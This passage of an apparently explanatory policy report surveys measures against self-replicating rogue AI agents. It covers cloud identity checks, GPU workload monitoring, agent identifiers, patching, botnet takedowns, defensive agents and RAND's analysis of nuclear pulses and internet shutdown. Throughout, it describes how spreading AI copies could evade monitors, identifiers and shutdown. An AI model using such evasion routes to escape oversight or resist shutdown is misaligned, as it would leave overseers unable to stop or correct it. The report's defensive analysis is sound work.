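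Universal identity checks would burden everyone who rents a server. Providers would have to store identity documents, which thieves could steal, and people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as journalists and dissidents, could no longer rent servers anonymously. Limiting the checks to powerful GPUs would spare most customers and still cover copies that run a large model on rented hardware, but it would miss copies that carry only instructions, because those can run on the cheapest server available.

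### Monitoring workloads and identifying agents

Cloud companies can also look for copies that are already running. A provider can see how busy a GPU is, how much data arrives and which addresses a machine contacts without reading the customer's files. If a new customer's server receives a large model and then starts probing strangers' machines, the provider would have good reason to call the customer. Automated monitoring of this kind is probably the only measure in the table that could work within 2.5 hours against copies with their own weights.

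Anything more detailed raises stronger objections, because a provider that inspected memory or decrypted traffic could see medical records, trade secrets and private messages, and a government could demand the same access for other purposes. There are also technical limits. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists tracing the hardware that a rogue AI runs on as an ability authorities need, but warns that this could be "effectively impossible".

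Agents that use ordinary online services would be easier to trace if they had identifiers, which are signed labels that an agent presents to each service and that lead back to a responsible person. If two copies used the same label from different places, the issuer could notice and cancel it. But a rogue agent could leave the label off, so the system would catch it only if services turned away agents without one. Services would then have to tell unlabelled agents from people, perhaps by asking people to identify themselves.

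If an agent used the same identifying label everywhere, companies could track it across services, such as its owner's bank and doctor. Using a different label for each service, with only the issuer able to link them, would reduce this risk. Courts could decide when the issuer had to reveal the owner, but a copy could spread long before a court ruled.

### Patching and takedowns

Repairing security flaws reduces an agent's chance of success, which directly slows growth. Halving the success rate of Qwen3.6-27B would give defenders five hours instead of 2.5. Owners can also patch without deciding whether an intruder is a person, a conventional worm or an AI system. The main drawbacks are staff time and interruptions to service, and many owners put patching off. In a comment under Schneier's *AI Worm* (2026), a reader repeats the Toronto preprint's reminder that a patch for the flaw exploited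 by the WannaCry and NotPetya worms had been available for months before either struck.

Police and network operators usually fight a botnet by seizing the servers that send it commands. In 2021, police from eight countries took over the servers behind Emotet, a large botnet, and made arrests, but it was spreading again within a year. A similar operation might be possible against the Toronto worm, since its copies depend on shared GPU machines. Agents that each carry a complete model don't depend on shared servers, so police would have to reach them one at a time.

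They might also have to do so in several countries. The Decoder reports that Palisade has written that a chain across borders would be a jurisdictional nightmare for anyone trying to shut it down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly notes that when agents from many organisations share an open network, no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown across all of it. Deleting software from a private computer abroad could also break local law or damage the machine, and the owner may know nothing about the agent.

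Governments would first have to agree on what they were dealing with. In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise by the American research institute RAND, participants acted as senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Establishing who was responsible emerged as a key need. A government that mistook the agents' attack for one by a foreign state could retaliate against a country whose computers had also been attacked.

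Defenders could release their own agents, which Clark imagines as white blood cells, to fight hostile agents on the internet. They could act much faster than police, but a defensive agent that copied itself onto other people's computers would need the same abilities as the agents it hunted. A mistake in its instructions would leave owners with a second intruder. Defensive agents that stay on machines whose owners have invited them are much safer, but they leave all other machines unprotected.

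### Nuclear pulses and switching off the internet

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do if these measures failed. He assumes a globally distributed AI that poses an imminent and catastrophic threat, which is far beyond anything seen in experiments or incidents so far. He examines three options that might work worldwide and at short notice.

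The most violent way to remove unsupervised copies is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude. The resulting electromagnetic pulse can destroy electronics on the ground, but one explosion produces a strong enough field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Buildings also protect the electronics inside them, and a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold. Data centres might therefore survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

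Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but still enormously harmful, because hospitals, banks and power companies depend on it. Vermeer examines several ways to do it:

- Governments could make the largest network operators withdraw the routes that tell traffic where to go. Most of these operators are probably outside the United States.
- They could disable the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run these servers have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI that stored the numerical addresses would not need the names.
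- They could disconnect the exchanges where networks meet. Disabling the top 10 to 20, along with groups of undersea cables, would disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

Each of these measures would at best slow the copies or stop them from spreading. Existing copies would keep running, and people would have to coordinate their removal without the internet.

The last option is specialised AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread to use up the computing power a rogue AI needs, and hunter-killer programs that would delete the rogue AI. Both are speculative, and either could get out of control. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against a rogue AI that has already spread worldwide. He recommends that governments plan together before a crisis and focus mainly on prevention.

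Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as isolating part of a network or cutting power to a data centre, but he thinks they would probably be better when authorities know where the copies are. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* similarly describes shutdown as fairly straightforward while a system is confined to data centres, and much harder once it has spread to personal computers. Air and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B on a data-centre GPU but consider it small enough for a high-end consumer graphics card, so cutting power to data centres would already miss some machines that could run it.
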